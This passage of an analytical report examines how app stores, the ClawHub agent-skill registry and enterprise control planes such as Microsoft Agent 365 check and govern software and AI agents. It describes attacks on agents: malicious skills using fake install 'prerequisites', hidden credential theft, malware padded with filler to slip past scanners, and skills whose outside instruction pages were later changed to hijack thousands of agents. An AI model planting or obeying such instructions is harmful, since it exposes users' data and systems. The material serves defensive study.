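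Apple has often removed such apps only after someone outside the company pointed them out. It took down two thirds of the 18 apps the Post had flagged, according to SC Media's *Scam apps prevalent in Apple store*. It also removed all 26 imitation wallets after Kaspersky disclosed them. According to AppleInsider, Apple removed Freecash, an app that sold user data, only after being asked about the problem. Such tips were common enough that Apple staff had a name for them, "under the bus" complaints, because a rival or a journalist had thrown the app under the bus.

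This doesn't prove that Apple is slower to act against apps that earn it more. Scams that Apple finds itself rarely make the news, so the published cases make it look more dependent on outsiders than it is. A better test would compare how long high-earning and low-earning scams of the same kind stayed in the store. Apple has the dates and earnings but does not include them in its annual figures.

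Apple stood to earn no commission from the fake Ledger app's thefts, because the thieves took coins straight from people's wallets and no payment went through the store. The app still passed review and stayed up for two weeks, so something other than the commission must explain at least some of the failures.

Pressure for speed seems a likelier cause. Apple promised developers that it would finish half of its reviews within 24 hours and 90% within 48, and claimed in court to be finishing 96% within 24 hours. Developers notice and complain when a review is late, but users never find out that a reviewer spent five minutes on an app instead of an hour. The judge found that Apple had been slow to hire more reviewers or adopt better automated tools, even though an expert for Epic put the store's operating margin above 75%. Apple could evidently have afforded more checking, but most of the benefit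 would have gone to other people, as in the worked example with the $200 review.

Users may also take less care because they know that Apple reviews apps. The programmer Simon Willison paid $19 for a TV remote app called "Smart Things" while looking for Samsung's official app, SmartThings. He had assumed that the review process wouldn't let a lookalike appear in that search (Willison, 2021, *6th June 2021*). App review does stop a good deal of malware and fraud, but the scams that get through benefit from the trust it creates.

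### What competition does to checking

Apple told the court that it needed exclusive control over iPhone apps to keep users safe. The judge accepted part of this argument, finding that requiring every app to go through one store improved security, mainly because human reviewers caught apps that would have tricked people into installing them or granting permissions. With several stores, an attacker would only need to get past the one with the weakest review.

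But the judge also found that Apple could review apps without being their only distributor. It could check an app, sign it and return it to the developer to sell anywhere. Apple already does something similar on Macs, where an automated scan called notarization lets developers distribute apps outside its store without triggering a warning. Federighi testified that 110 instances of malware got past this scan in 2020, but the judge thought a fuller review involving people could do as well as the App Store's. So security was a good argument for reviewing every app, but less so for making Apple the only seller. Apple still won on Epic's federal antitrust claims and kept its exclusive control of distribution.

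Rival stores might check apps more or less strictly than Apple does, depending partly on whom they want to attract. A store that competes for cautious users has reason to be strict, and one of Epic's experts agreed that a Disney store would plausibly screen apps more rigorously than Apple does. A store that competes for developers might offer looser rules, and large developers that make money from personal data would gain the most from them. Those developers also depend least on Apple's store to be discovered. The experts disagreed about whether several review teams would notice more threats between them or learn more slowly because each saw fewer. The judge found both effects plausible and had no evidence on which was larger.

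Android phones have long allowed several stores, so they offer some evidence about the effect of competition. The judge considered Google Play, the main store, secure, but some of the others carried blacklisted apps. A Nokia report attributed Android's higher rate of malware to such stores. Careful and careless stores operated side by side, so competition does not seem to have moved every store toward the same standard. Google also adopted automated review before Apple, although that may reflect Google's engineering habits more than competition.

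Other factors complicate the comparison. Android also had weaker technical barriers between apps, which could raise malware rates regardless of what the stores did. Google Play's rivals also did not compete with it on equal terms. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, an appeals court upheld a three-year injunction that stops Google from giving phone makers, carriers and developers certain benefits in return for favoring its store.

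The European Union has come closer to trying the arrangement that the judge described. Since March 2024, its Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow other stores on iPhones there. Apple still notarizes every app, using automated scans and human reviewers to look for malware and fraud and to check that the app does what its developer claims. Each store sets its own rules on everything else. In February 2025, for example, the store AltStore PAL began to offer a pornography app that Apple had notarized but would not allow in its own store.

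Rival stores in Europe have therefore checked at least content differently. It is hard to tell whether they would look harder for malware while Apple does the basic security check for all of them. The rules are still changing, and Apple announced another set of changes for apps in the EU in August 2026.

If all stores had to apply the same minimum check but could compete on anything beyond it, a publisher couldn't avoid that check by going to the most careless store. This works on iPhones because Apple controls the operating system and can refuse to run an app it hasn't notarized. Nobody has that control over agents in general, so a publisher rejected by one open catalog can try the next.

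### When the product changes after approval

Apple's contract requires developers to resubmit an app whenever they change it. A dishonest developer can get around this by building an app that is controlled from a server. The app can run as a puzzle game during the review and show a fake investment service a week later. The judge found that Apple had limited ability to stop these "Jekyll and Hyde" apps, though newer tools that observe an app as it runs may have helped. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had changed in this way to commit fraud. Many of the imitation wallets Kaspersky found had also entered the store as games or calculators.

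The problem is worse when most of the product runs on the developer's own computers. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, has a store of add-ons also called skills, though these are voice apps, not the bundles of instructions that AI agents use. *SkillScanner* (2023) explains that Amazon hosts a skill's front end, which lists the things a user might say and what each of them means, but the back end, which decides how Alexa replies, can sit on the developer's server. A quiz skill could therefore pass review and later start asking players for their card numbers without any change to the files Amazon holds.

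Amazon tests an Alexa skill's functions, voice interface, security and policy compliance before listing it. But *Are you home alone?* (2020) observes that Amazon seldom vets the skill again for a long time afterward, except in special cases such as offensive language. *A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (2021) describes another study, of how Amazon handled 234 submissions, which concluded that the vetting was largely manual, with limited testing of the skills' replies.

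A team from Ruhr-Universität Bochum and North Carolina State University studied 90,194 skills from the Alexa stores of seven countries. They found that an attacker could publish a skill under any developer name, and could change the back end after approval to trick users into revealing sensitive information, as reported in The Hacker News' *ALERT* (2021). The fake name is the easier problem to fix, since Amazon could ask publishers to prove who they are. The study does not measure how many attackers had done either.

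*SkillVet* (2021) covers more than 199,000 skills and comes closer to measuring actual conduct. It found that 43% did not fully disclose what they did with people's data. Some bypassed Alexa's permission system by collecting personal details on an outside website. The researchers reported the issues they found, and 13% had been resolved by the time they published. They also describe the skill market as one that grew quickly without a clear business model. This is another reason to doubt that commissions are the main cause of weak checks, since Amazon's checks were weak even though there was little for it to take a commission on.

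A one-time review cannot catch a skill that becomes harmful later. The Alexa survey recommends that the store recertify a skill whenever the developer changes the front or back end, and that the store get access to the back-end code. The survey acknowledges that this would slow developers down. It would also be expensive. If a thorough review cost $200, as in the earlier example, a publisher that made one change a week would need $10,400 worth of reviews a year. The store would also have to know when a skill had changed, and it can't see changes made on somebody else's server.

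Limiting what a product can do takes less work than reviewing it. If an iPhone app has no permission to use the microphone, its developer cannot make it start recording by editing a file on a server. Permissions help less against an app that asks for a password, because the user hands it over willingly.

The Alexa problem is worse for many AI agents. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can replace the underlying model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools without changing the registry entry. Even an honest company might make the agent less safe this way without realizing it. To detect such changes, the registry operator would have to keep testing the agent unannounced, from accounts the company could not distinguish from those of ordinary customers.

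## ClawHub: an open registry of agent skills after a malware campaign

Unlike Apple, which reviews every app, ClawHub, OpenClaw's catalog of skills, started with hardly any checks. At the beginning of 2026, a publisher needed only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Publishing was free and required no proof of identity.

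A malicious skill can do a lot of damage. Once a user installs a skill, the agent gives its instructions high authority, and the user's one approval covers every later session. OpenClaw also had access to the user's whole system by default. A skill can include a script, which the agent runs without reading the code, so the agent sees only the script's output. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato demonstrated this with a skill that made GIFs as promised while its script encrypted the user's files with ransomware.

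### The ClawHavoc campaign

Another security company, Koi, raised the alarm in *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026). Its researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and confirmed each of the agent's findings. They identified 341 malicious skills, of which 335 used nearly the same method and seemed to come from a single campaign. Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc and disclosed it on 1 February 2026.

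Most of the malicious skills relied on persuading users to install malware. A listing might offer to summarize YouTube videos, with professional-looking documentation that included a "prerequisites" section. This section told the user to first install another program or paste a command into the terminal. Either step downloaded malware from elsewhere. On Macs, the malware was a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, chat logs, documents and the keys that programmers use to log in to servers. The Windows version could record keystrokes.

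Six skills used other methods. Two contained working code for searching a betting market and a hidden line that gave the attacker control of the computer. Another posed as a weather tool and sent out the agent's stored credentials.

Koi counted 111 malicious skills disguised as tools for cryptocurrency users, who are lucrative targets, and 29 with names that imitated ClawHub's own, such as "clawhubb". According to Li and colleagues, the attackers also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills would appear above honest ones. These figures were easy to fake, yet users who can't find out who published a skill have little else to judge it by.

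### Why the counts differ

Within days, Antiy's *ClawHavoc* reported a much higher count of at least 1,184 malicious skills. Li and colleagues trace those skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Koi then raised its own count to 824 on 16 February. The two counts probably don't conflict, because Antiy counted every malicious skill that had ever appeared on ClawHub, including those the operators had already removed, while Koi counted what it found by scanning the catalog as it grew.

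*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports a later figure from the registry itself, the number of skills in the catalog on 31 May that ClawHub's automated review classified as malicious. Koc, Rivera and their colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

| Count | Date (2026) | What it covers | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 1 February | All skills then listed | 341 of 2,857 | 12% |
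| Antiy | 5 February | Skills that had ever appeared | At least 1,184 | Unknown |
| Koi, update | 16 February | The larger catalog | 824 of about 10,700 | 8% |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | Latest version of each skill | 206 of 67,453 | 0.3% |

Antiy's count of 1,184 skills can't be expressed as a share of the catalog because there is no matching total. The catalog held 3,498 skills after the main removals, but many of the 1,184 were no longer among them.

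Most of the fall in the share of malicious skills, from 12% to 0.3%, could have happened without any screening, because the catalog grew 24-fold. If all 341 of the original malicious skills had stayed up and nobody had added another, they would have made up only 0.5% of the catalog at the end of May. The share is also a poor measure of harm, since one popular malicious skill can hurt more people than many that are rarely installed.

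Some published shares are higher because they use a different definition. The Hacker News reported an analysis in which 283 of 3,984 skills, about 7%, had serious flaws that exposed passwords or other credentials. A careless but honest publisher could write such a skill. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillProbe*, audited 2,500 ClawHub skills and found that more than 90% of the most popular ones failed. Their audit begins with several separate checks, and an objection from any one of them is enough to stop a skill. Few people would conclude that nine in ten popular skills are out to rob their users, so the figure mainly reflects how strict the audit was. (It also suggests that a high download count is no guarantee of quality.)

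### From VirusTotal to SkillSpector

ClawHub's operators reacted within days. They removed many of the skills or hid them from search, although Antiy found that they had missed some. They also gave signed-in users a way to report suspicious skills. About a week after Koi's disclosure, they announced that VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs, would scan everything on ClawHub.

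According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub packs a skill's files into one archive and computes a fingerprint from the contents. If VirusTotal has already analyzed the same archive, it returns the earlier result. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the archive, and a Google language model reads the instructions and any scripts and summarizes what they do, such as downloading outside code or opening private files.

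ClawHub automatically approves skills the model labels "benign", puts a warning on "suspicious" ones but leaves them available, and blocks downloads of "malicious" ones. It repeats the scan every day in case a skill has changed or VirusTotal has new information. The announcement called the scan "not a silver bullet" and warned that harmful instructions in ordinary language might not match any known virus.

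Daily scans also can't detect a change on somebody else's website. Li and colleagues describe a June 2026 experiment in which researchers at Air Security published a skill with harmless files that told the agent to consult an outside page of documentation. Every scanner cleared the skill. Once people had installed it, the researchers changed the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. The same group examined 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 of them relied on at least one outside source of instructions that somebody could change in this way.

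OpenClaw also built its own reviewer, ClawScan, which began as an AI agent that checked skills against a list of known risks. On 1 June, OpenClaw announced a larger system with NVIDIA. Three scanners now examine each new version of a skill. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware, and a simpler static analysis program searches the files for dangerous patterns. NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between a skill's stated purpose and what it does.

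ClawScan, which runs on an OpenAI model, reads all three results along with the skill's origin and moderation history, then rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's findings are advisory and can't block a skill by themselves. According to OpenClaw, all this happens before the skill enters the catalog. Each skill also gets a "Skill Card" that lists its publisher, its abilities and ClawScan's findings. ClawHub verifies this information instead of relying on the publisher's description.

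ClawHub dealt quickly with a smaller problem that month. Manifold Security had found 23 skills that outsiders had published under names beginning with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/". Underhill (2026) calls this practice scope squatting in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*. ClawHub tightened its naming rules on 17 June, the day Manifold made its findings public, and had removed all 23 skills by 19 June, according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*. There was no evidence that any of them contained malicious code.

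### Who gains from the checking

ClawHub is an open-source project that doesn't charge for listings, so it loses no fee when it blocks a skill and avoids the conflict of interest that a commission creates. But its operators also have no income from the catalog to spend on checks, which are expensive. OpenClaw said in June that it was scanning thousands of new skills and updates a day, using millions of tokens (the units in which AI companies bill for text).

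Reputation is the more obvious motive. People won't give an agent access to their email if they expect its skills to rob them, and OpenClaw admitted in June that skills' bad reputation "is earned". The companies behind the scanners get publicity, since every skill page links to a VirusTotal report and every skill in one of the most popular catalogs now comes with a Skill Card in NVIDIA's format.

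Publicity seems to have produced real checks quickly, but it probably encourages ClawHub to add new scanners more than to improve existing ones. A partnership with NVIDIA makes a good announcement, whereas hardly anyone would notice if VirusTotal's catch rate on skills rose from 25% to 40%, because ClawHub doesn't display a catch rate. The pressure may also fade once journalists lose interest, while attackers can come back at any time.

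The security companies that exposed the campaign had a commercial motive too. Koi's post promotes a free tool for checking skills and ends with a pitch for its paid product. Palo Alto Networks now sells that product and advertises it in a report on ClawHub by Unit 42, its research team. Such companies profit from finding malware, so they have good reason to look for it where the operator has not. They also sell more when customers are frightened, which could lead them to overcount. Koi made its count easier to trust by publishing the names of all 341 skills, and Trend Micro separately confirmed that skills on ClawHub were spreading the same Mac malware.

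This kind of scrutiny costs the registry nothing and does not depend on its goodwill. However, it began only after hundreds of malicious skills were available to download, and a security company can stop looking whenever it expects another subject to attract more customers.

### Three scanners that seldom agree

Only 468 of the 67,453 skills (0.69%) were flagged by all three scanners. Of the 35,600 skills with any flag, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner. Koc and colleagues had expected the scanners to flag mostly the same skills.

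Part of the reason is that the scanners flag at very different rates. SkillSpector flagged 49% of the catalog, VirusTotal 8% and static analysis 7%. If each had flagged skills at random at those rates, all three would have agreed on about 167 skills. They agreed on 468, which is more than chance would predict but far fewer than the 4,434 they would have agreed on if the other two had flagged everything that static analysis did.

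The authors argue that the scanners detect different dangers. Among the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 73% and SkillSpector only 7%. Among the 25,504 rated suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. This is consistent with VirusTotal detecting malware and SkillSpector detecting skills that have too much power or disclose too little. But ClawScan receives the scanners' results before it rates a skill, so its ratings aren't an independent test of the scanners. The authors acknowledge that their labels come from an AI model, not human reviewers.

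Some skills are hard even for a person to judge. One copies the user's meeting notes to local files by using the login of an app on the same computer. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawScan rated it clean because it openly does what it says. Another skill, a remote control for Roku televisions, came from a known OpenClaw maintainer, but its description didn't properly disclose some of the ways to send it commands, and ClawScan rated it suspicious.

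ClawScan also rated a browsing skill malicious because it advertised ways around the tests websites use to keep bots out. That skill may do exactly what its user wants, but it harms the websites. So the registry gives some weight to harm to third parties.

OpenClaw deserves credit for publishing data that make ClawHub's own scanners look unreliable, along with scan results for every skill in the study, so that others could work on the problem. An operator interested only in appearances would have had little reason to publish them.

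Still, the data can't show how much the scanners miss. Three scanners would often disagree if they were bad, but also if they were good and looked for different dangers. To find out which is the case, someone has to examine a set of skills without seeing the scanners' results, then compare the findings.

### How much the scanners catch

Xiong and Zhang (2026), two researchers at Monash University in Australia, did this in *After the Party*. They first measured how much there was to check. The catalog grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in the 91 days to 22 June, when 77.86% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment from any user. 85% of the skills the researchers could read contained signs of privileged access, such as running commands (58%) or connecting to the internet (57%). Most of these skills are presumably harmless, since an agent needs such access to be of much use. But few showed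 any sign that another user had looked at them closely.

Automated scanners therefore do most of the checking, and Xiong and Zhang tested three that ClawHub was using: VirusTotal, static analysis and a scanner based on a language model. To match each skill's files exactly to the scanners' results, they kept only skills whose current version was identical to the one in a copy of ClawHub's public file archive that they had saved in March. This left 276 skills, of which at least one scanner had flagged 122 and none had flagged the other 154.

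The researchers drew 180 skills from these, 80 with a flag and 100 without. Two reviewers with five and seven years' experience independently assessed each one without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They decided that 69 raised a definite concern and deserved human review. The researchers weighted the results to represent all 276.

| Scanner | Problem skills it flagged (sensitivity) | Acceptable skills it wrongly flagged |
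|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 19% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 5% |

VirusTotal and static analysis missed at least three quarters of the problem skills, about the same share as the cheap scan in the earlier worked example. The language model missed far fewer but raised more false alarms. Of the skills that no scanner flagged, 24% still merited review.

These rates also imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag. All three scanners missed about 37 of those (24% of 154), so together they caught about 70, or 65%, only slightly better than the language model's 61%. The false alarm rate would rise from 19% to about 31% if ClawHub acted on a flag from any scanner. Koc and colleagues recommend several layers of scanning because each scanner has its own blind spots, but in this sample, at least, the extra layers added little.

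VirusTotal could still be worth running. The reviewers were looking for anything that deserved a second look, including risks to privacy and money, so their criteria were much broader than malice. A scanner designed to recognize known malware will miss many of those risks even if it detects malware very well. Because the criteria were so broad, the 24% also does not mean that a quarter of the unflagged skills were malicious.

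The sample is also small and unusual. It excludes every skill published or updated after 20 March, a large part of the catalog. The true rate behind the 61% estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 70% for these 276 skills, and may be quite different for the rest. The test can't measure how well ClawScan performs when it weighs all the evidence together, as it now does.

A test on confirmed malware suggests the same. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) collected malicious skills from ClawHub, including some from the ClawHavoc campaign, for *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*. Tools that matched known signatures or read only a skill's text missed up to 89% of the skills whose danger lay in their instructions or in how their parts worked together. The 89% figure is the worst result among several tools, and the researchers were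 promoting their own method, which runs suspicious skills in an isolated environment to see what they do. They ran only skills that an existing marketplace scanner had also flagged, so their method can confirm a suspicion but wouldn't find skills that all the marketplace scanners had missed.

### What got through

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main defenses, and found five harmful skills still available to download. Two of them, published on 17 May, claimed to help financial traders. Each listed a "prerequisite" for the user to complete, which installed a password stealer. More than 300 skills had used the same trick in the original campaign. ClawHub's automated audit passed one of the two and gave no verdict on the other. The malware came from a new server, but the skills' wording was so close to the old pattern that the audit's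 failure is hard to excuse by calling the attack novel.

A third skill contained the original campaign's malware followed by 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip very large files to save time, and VirusTotal returned a clean result. The security company JFrog had publicly exposed this skill in March. It was still available in mid-May, so ClawHub needed someone to act on published warnings as well as better detection.

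The other two skills contained no conventional malware. One offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges and made the agent recommend products through links that paid the publisher. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time by editing a file on a website. The other had agents pool their users' money to launch a cryptocurrency token. The operator bought in first at the lowest price, and outside buyers, who might never have heard of ClawHub, could then mistake the agents' activity for real demand.

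After Unit 42 reported them, ClawHub deleted all five and banned the accounts. The five cases show that repeating a well-known attack could still work more than three months after the first disclosure. They are too few to estimate a miss rate, and Unit 42 did not publish how many skills it had examined.

Deleting a skill from a registry also doesn't remove it from the computers of people who installed it, because installing a skill means copying its files. Li and colleagues describe a campaign in July 2026 on another registry, skills.sh, in which a malicious skill reached 1.7 million recorded installations, though attackers can inflate such counters, so there may have been fewer victims. The sites that hosted the skill removed it within twelve hours of learning about it, but copies survived on other sites and on users' computers. A registry could solve this only if agents regularly checked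 whether their skills were still approved, and the current standard for skills has no way to do that.

Using several scanners can also give users false confidence. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reported that in November, a malicious skill was still on skills.sh with three independent security audits, all marked "PASS". If all three scanners have the same blind spot, the second and third passes add nothing, though a user would naturally take three passes as stronger evidence than one.

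### What outsiders can still check

Xiong and Zhang lost access to two sources during the Monash study. They had copied a public archive of skill files in March, but it was inaccessible when they tried to update their copy in June and was still offline on 19 July. ClawHub also stopped showing the text of users' comments, though it still showed how many each skill had.

They don't report a reason, and there may be an innocent one. An archive of everything ever published on ClawHub would include a lot of malware, and an operator might not want to keep distributing it. Losing the comments affects few skills, since only 1.7% had any, but users might use comments to warn others about harm, such as a skill emptying a wallet.

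The archive matters more because without it, outsiders can't easily recover earlier versions of a skill or establish whether a scanner approved a version that later turned out to be harmful. Xiong and Zhang could run their test only because they happened to have a copy. Anyone repeating it on newer skills would have to save the files before the publisher changed them or ClawHub took them down.

The data OpenClaw released in June partly make up for this. They include the text of the skills, with private details removed, and each scanner's results. But they cover only the latest version of each skill on one day, and the operator chose what to include. According to Koc and colleagues, people had independently verified some of the skills as malicious, but the first release leaves out those labels. With the labels, outsiders could at least work out how much of the known malware each scanner had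 caught.

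## Company control planes: Microsoft Agent 365 and its rivals

ClawHub's users pay nothing for its checks and have little say in how thorough they are. Companies, by contrast, pay for control planes to manage their own agents. Microsoft announced its control plane, Agent 365, in November 2025 and put it on general sale on 1 May 2026. By mid-November, customers had registered more than 50 million agents in it, according to Microsoft (2026).

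### From discovery to blocking

Agents built with Microsoft's own tools, such as Copilot Studio, appear in Agent 365's registry automatically. If an employee installs OpenClaw on a work laptop, the company has to find it. According to Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance*, Defender, its security software, and Intune, its device management software, look for OpenClaw on Windows computers and show the administrator which computers have it. Microsoft planned to add other popular agents, such as Claude Code. An agent on an employee's personal laptop would probably stay hidden, because the company doesn't manage that laptop.

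The next step is to give the agent an identity and an owner. An Entra Agent ID lets the company distinguish the agent's actions from those of the employee who built it. The registry also records who is responsible for the agent. If that person leaves, the administrator can assign a new owner.

The administrator can then limit what the agent can access, for example by giving the invoice agent the billing mailbox but not the payroll files. Entra can also refuse access when an agent shows signs of being hijacked. For agents built in Copilot Studio and those on employees' devices, the company can restrict connections to a list of approved websites.

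Agent 365 logs what agents do. On platforms that support this logging, an administrator can see what someone asked an agent to do, which tools and other agents it used, and whether it succeeded. If an invoice agent unexpectedly starts emailing customers, the log should help the company work out why.

Finally, the administrator can block or delete the agent. Microsoft also announced a preview, due in June 2026, in which Defender would stop a coding agent mid-task if it tried to send out sensitive data. In November it added controls that restrict a risky agent on someone's computer without affecting the employee's own access. This is useful because few administrators would want to cut off a senior employee's access because of a suspicious agent. But Intune blocks only the common ways of running OpenClaw, so a determined employee might still find a way to run it.

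Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month. A firm needs licenses only for people who manage, sponsor or use agents, so a firm of 10,000 staff would pay $1.8 million a year if all of them did and $540,000 if 3,000 did. Agent 365 also comes in the Microsoft 365 E7 bundle, which costs $99 per user per month, or $11.9 million a year for all 10,000 staff. Microsoft says a firm can see its list of agents without a special license but needs one to apply access policies and similar controls. Microsoft has also charged extra for security logs.

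### What Amazon and Google can see and stop

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made its own Agent Registry generally available on 31 August 2026. The registry automatically detects agents that run on AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents (AWS, 2026). Customers can also list agents that run on other clouds or on their own computers (InfoQ, *AWS Launches Agent Registry in Preview to Govern AI Agent Sprawl*, 2026), but somebody has to add those.

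The AWS registry works mainly as an internal catalog. An employee submits an entry, and a curator at the same company approves or rejects it. Other employees and their agents can find only approved entries. The software checks that an entry has the right format, while the curator decides whether the agent meets the company's standards for security and quality. Withdrawing approval hides an agent from searches, but the agent keeps running wherever it was before, according to Caylent, a consulting firm that helped test the registry.

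Google's Agent Registry has a similar limit. It automatically registers agents on supported Google Cloud services, but the customer has to enter the rest by hand. Google Cloud's *Use manual registration* warns that when a company lists an agent from a different project (a separate area of its Google account), the entry doesn't update if someone modifies or removes the agent, so the company has to correct it. A separate Google product, Agent Gateway, offers more control. It can govern agents' outgoing traffic, but only if the traffic passes through it.

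| | Agents found automatically | Other agents | What an administrator can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Those built with Microsoft's tools, and some on Windows computers | Connections to other companies' platforms | Access to systems that use Entra; the agent itself on some platforms |
| AWS Agent Registry | Those on AgentCore | Entries that customers add | Discovery through the catalog |
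| Google Agent Registry | Those on supported Google Cloud services | Entries that customers add | With Agent Gateway, outgoing traffic that passes through it |

Amazon also offers AWS Greenlight, released in preview on 1 December 2026, which enforces rules on agents while they work. A customer writes the rules in plain language, and the service turns them into formal logic. According to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026), it then looks for gaps and conflicts, including combinations of permissions that would let an agent do something unintended. For example, a company might require a manager's approval for refunds above $500 but forget that an agent could send the same customer two refunds of $300.

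Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, contrasts this with ordinary testing, which covers only the situations testers try. A mathematical proof can cover every situation the rules describe. But it can't supply a rule nobody thought to write, and the plain-language version of a rule may not mean quite what the customer intended. A proof that an agent never sends a refund above $500 wouldn't stop it from sending a $400 refund to a fraudster.

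### A buyer with its own money at stake

In the earlier worked example, the registry operator chose the cheap scan because other people bore most of the harm. A company using a control plane chooses the checks and also bears much of the harm, so it has a good reason to pay for controls that work. If an agent deletes the company's customer records, for example, the company has to restore them, apologize and perhaps pay compensation.

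A large company can also judge a control plane better than a typical user can judge a skill. It can build an agent that tries to copy confidential files, run it in a safe environment, and see how long the control plane takes to raise an alarm. If it raises none, the company can ask for improvements before renewing a contract worth $1.8 million a year. Users of a skill catalog don't have comparable bargaining power.

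Suppose a firm of 10,000 staff expects its agents to do $10 million of harm a year. If the firm bears all of that harm, Agent 365 pays for itself by preventing 18% of it. If half falls on outsiders, the firm saves only half as much from each accident it prevents, so the product has to prevent 36% to pay for itself. The model works best for firms whose agents mainly endanger the firm itself.

Sellers have a reason besides the license fee to provide effective controls. AWS chief executive Matt Garman says customers often cite a lack of trust as the reason they don't put agents to work (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). Amazon earns money when customers run agents on its computers, so a control that persuades a bank to let agents move money could earn Amazon much more than the price of the control.

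Garman illustrated the problem with an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37% (Garman said about 35%). This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, so it overstates the danger for an agent that checks its own work. But it helps explain why a customer might tolerate an unreliable chatbot and still refuse to let an equally unreliable agent work alone.

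A seller profits when customers feel confident, though, and customers can feel confident in agents that aren't safe. A dashboard full of green lights might persuade a bank to deploy more agents even if the dashboard misses most of their mistakes. The bank would eventually find out about mistakes that cost it money, but it might never find out about those that cost other people money.

### Microsoft as its own customer

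Microsoft uses Agent 365 to manage its own agents, which makes the company a useful test case. Microsoft reported that it had more than 100,000 agents when it announced the product. It later had hundreds of thousands, according to RCPmag's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion*.

The company lets employees build simple, low-risk agents for themselves but requires more documentation for agents that serve whole teams or handle sensitive data. When an employee leaves, it deletes the agents that belonged only to that person, but someone has to confirm that they are still accountable for a team's agent. These rules address the common problem of agents with no owner, which can keep their access to company files for years after everyone has forgotten why they exist.

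The registry helps Microsoft's administrators find ownerless, unused and duplicate agents. They also used it to examine, within minutes, the activity of 58,000 users of a new agent called Cowork. Microsoft's staff still check the inventory for errors and settle discrepancies with the product teams, so the list evidently needs human work to be complete and accurate. The company acknowledges that it is still working out how to run Agent 365, and that the risk signals and automation are still developing.

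All this is decent evidence that the product saves administrators time. But Microsoft's accounts don't include the number of harmful incidents at the company before and after it adopted the product, and no outside researcher seems to have made that comparison at other companies. The 50 million registered agents show only that customers use the registry.

A large company could test whether the controls reduce harm by introducing them in a random order across its departments and comparing the departments that have them with those still waiting. It would need to measure harm independently of the new software, for example by counting the mistaken payments its accountants find. Otherwise the departments with better monitoring would report more incidents and look more dangerous. Microsoft or one of its larger customers could run this study, but Microsoft has limited reason to because the product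 already sells without it.

### What it costs to leave

A buyer can demand improvements only if it can credibly threaten to leave. Switching costs are what a customer must spend or give up to change suppliers, including staff time and disruption. Lock-in occurs when these costs are high enough to keep a dissatisfied customer from leaving.

Basic descriptions of agents are fairly easy to move. Google's registry can import an agent's Agent Card (its standard Agent2Agent description) from a web address or a file. Okta, which sells login and identity software, has a registry that can import a customer's agents from Microsoft, AWS and Salesforce. So Microsoft's customers can at least take a list of their agents to a rival.

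A company that switches suppliers can usually save its old logs as files, but the new supplier's software may not be able to read them. The company could then lose its record of each agent's normal behavior. Identities are harder to move than logs because every system that accepts an Entra Agent ID would have to be changed to accept a different one. The company would probably also have to rewrite and retest its access policies, since they refer to those identities and to Microsoft's own risk signals.

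Switching registries takes some work even within Microsoft's own products. Microsoft decided to merge its agent registries into Agent 365 and retire the old interface for registering agents. Customers who used that interface will have to register their agents again, according to a Microsoft notice in itelio's *(Updated) Simplifying agent management with Agent 365*. Moving to another company's registry would take at least that much work, and would also require new identities and policies.

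Suppose a company has 2,000 agents, and moving each one to a rival's product takes two hours of staff time at $100 an hour. Switching would cost $400,000, so Microsoft could keep the customer even if the rival's product were worth almost $400,000 more over the life of the contract. That sum is modest next to an annual bill of $1.8 million, but it rises with every agent the company adds, and a botched move could leave some agents with no controls.

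A company may also depend on Microsoft for the knowledge its agents use. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *Microsoft Wants to Run the Agentic Enterprise*, describes Microsoft IQ, which is meant to turn a company's working knowledge into something its agents can use and improve. Hinchcliffe argues that technology chiefs have to decide who controls that knowledge. If agents work much better with it, a company might keep a mediocre control plane rather than lose that knowledge.

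### What registry sync moves

Microsoft answers worries about lock-in by saying that Agent 365 also handles other companies' agents. A feature called registry sync lets an administrator connect platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI and copy their agents' details into Microsoft's list. These details include each agent's name, owner and tools and, for some platforms, a record of its activity. In the preview version that Microsoft documents, the administrator had to start each sync manually, and scheduled syncs were planned for later. An agent created just after a sync would be missing from the list until the next one.

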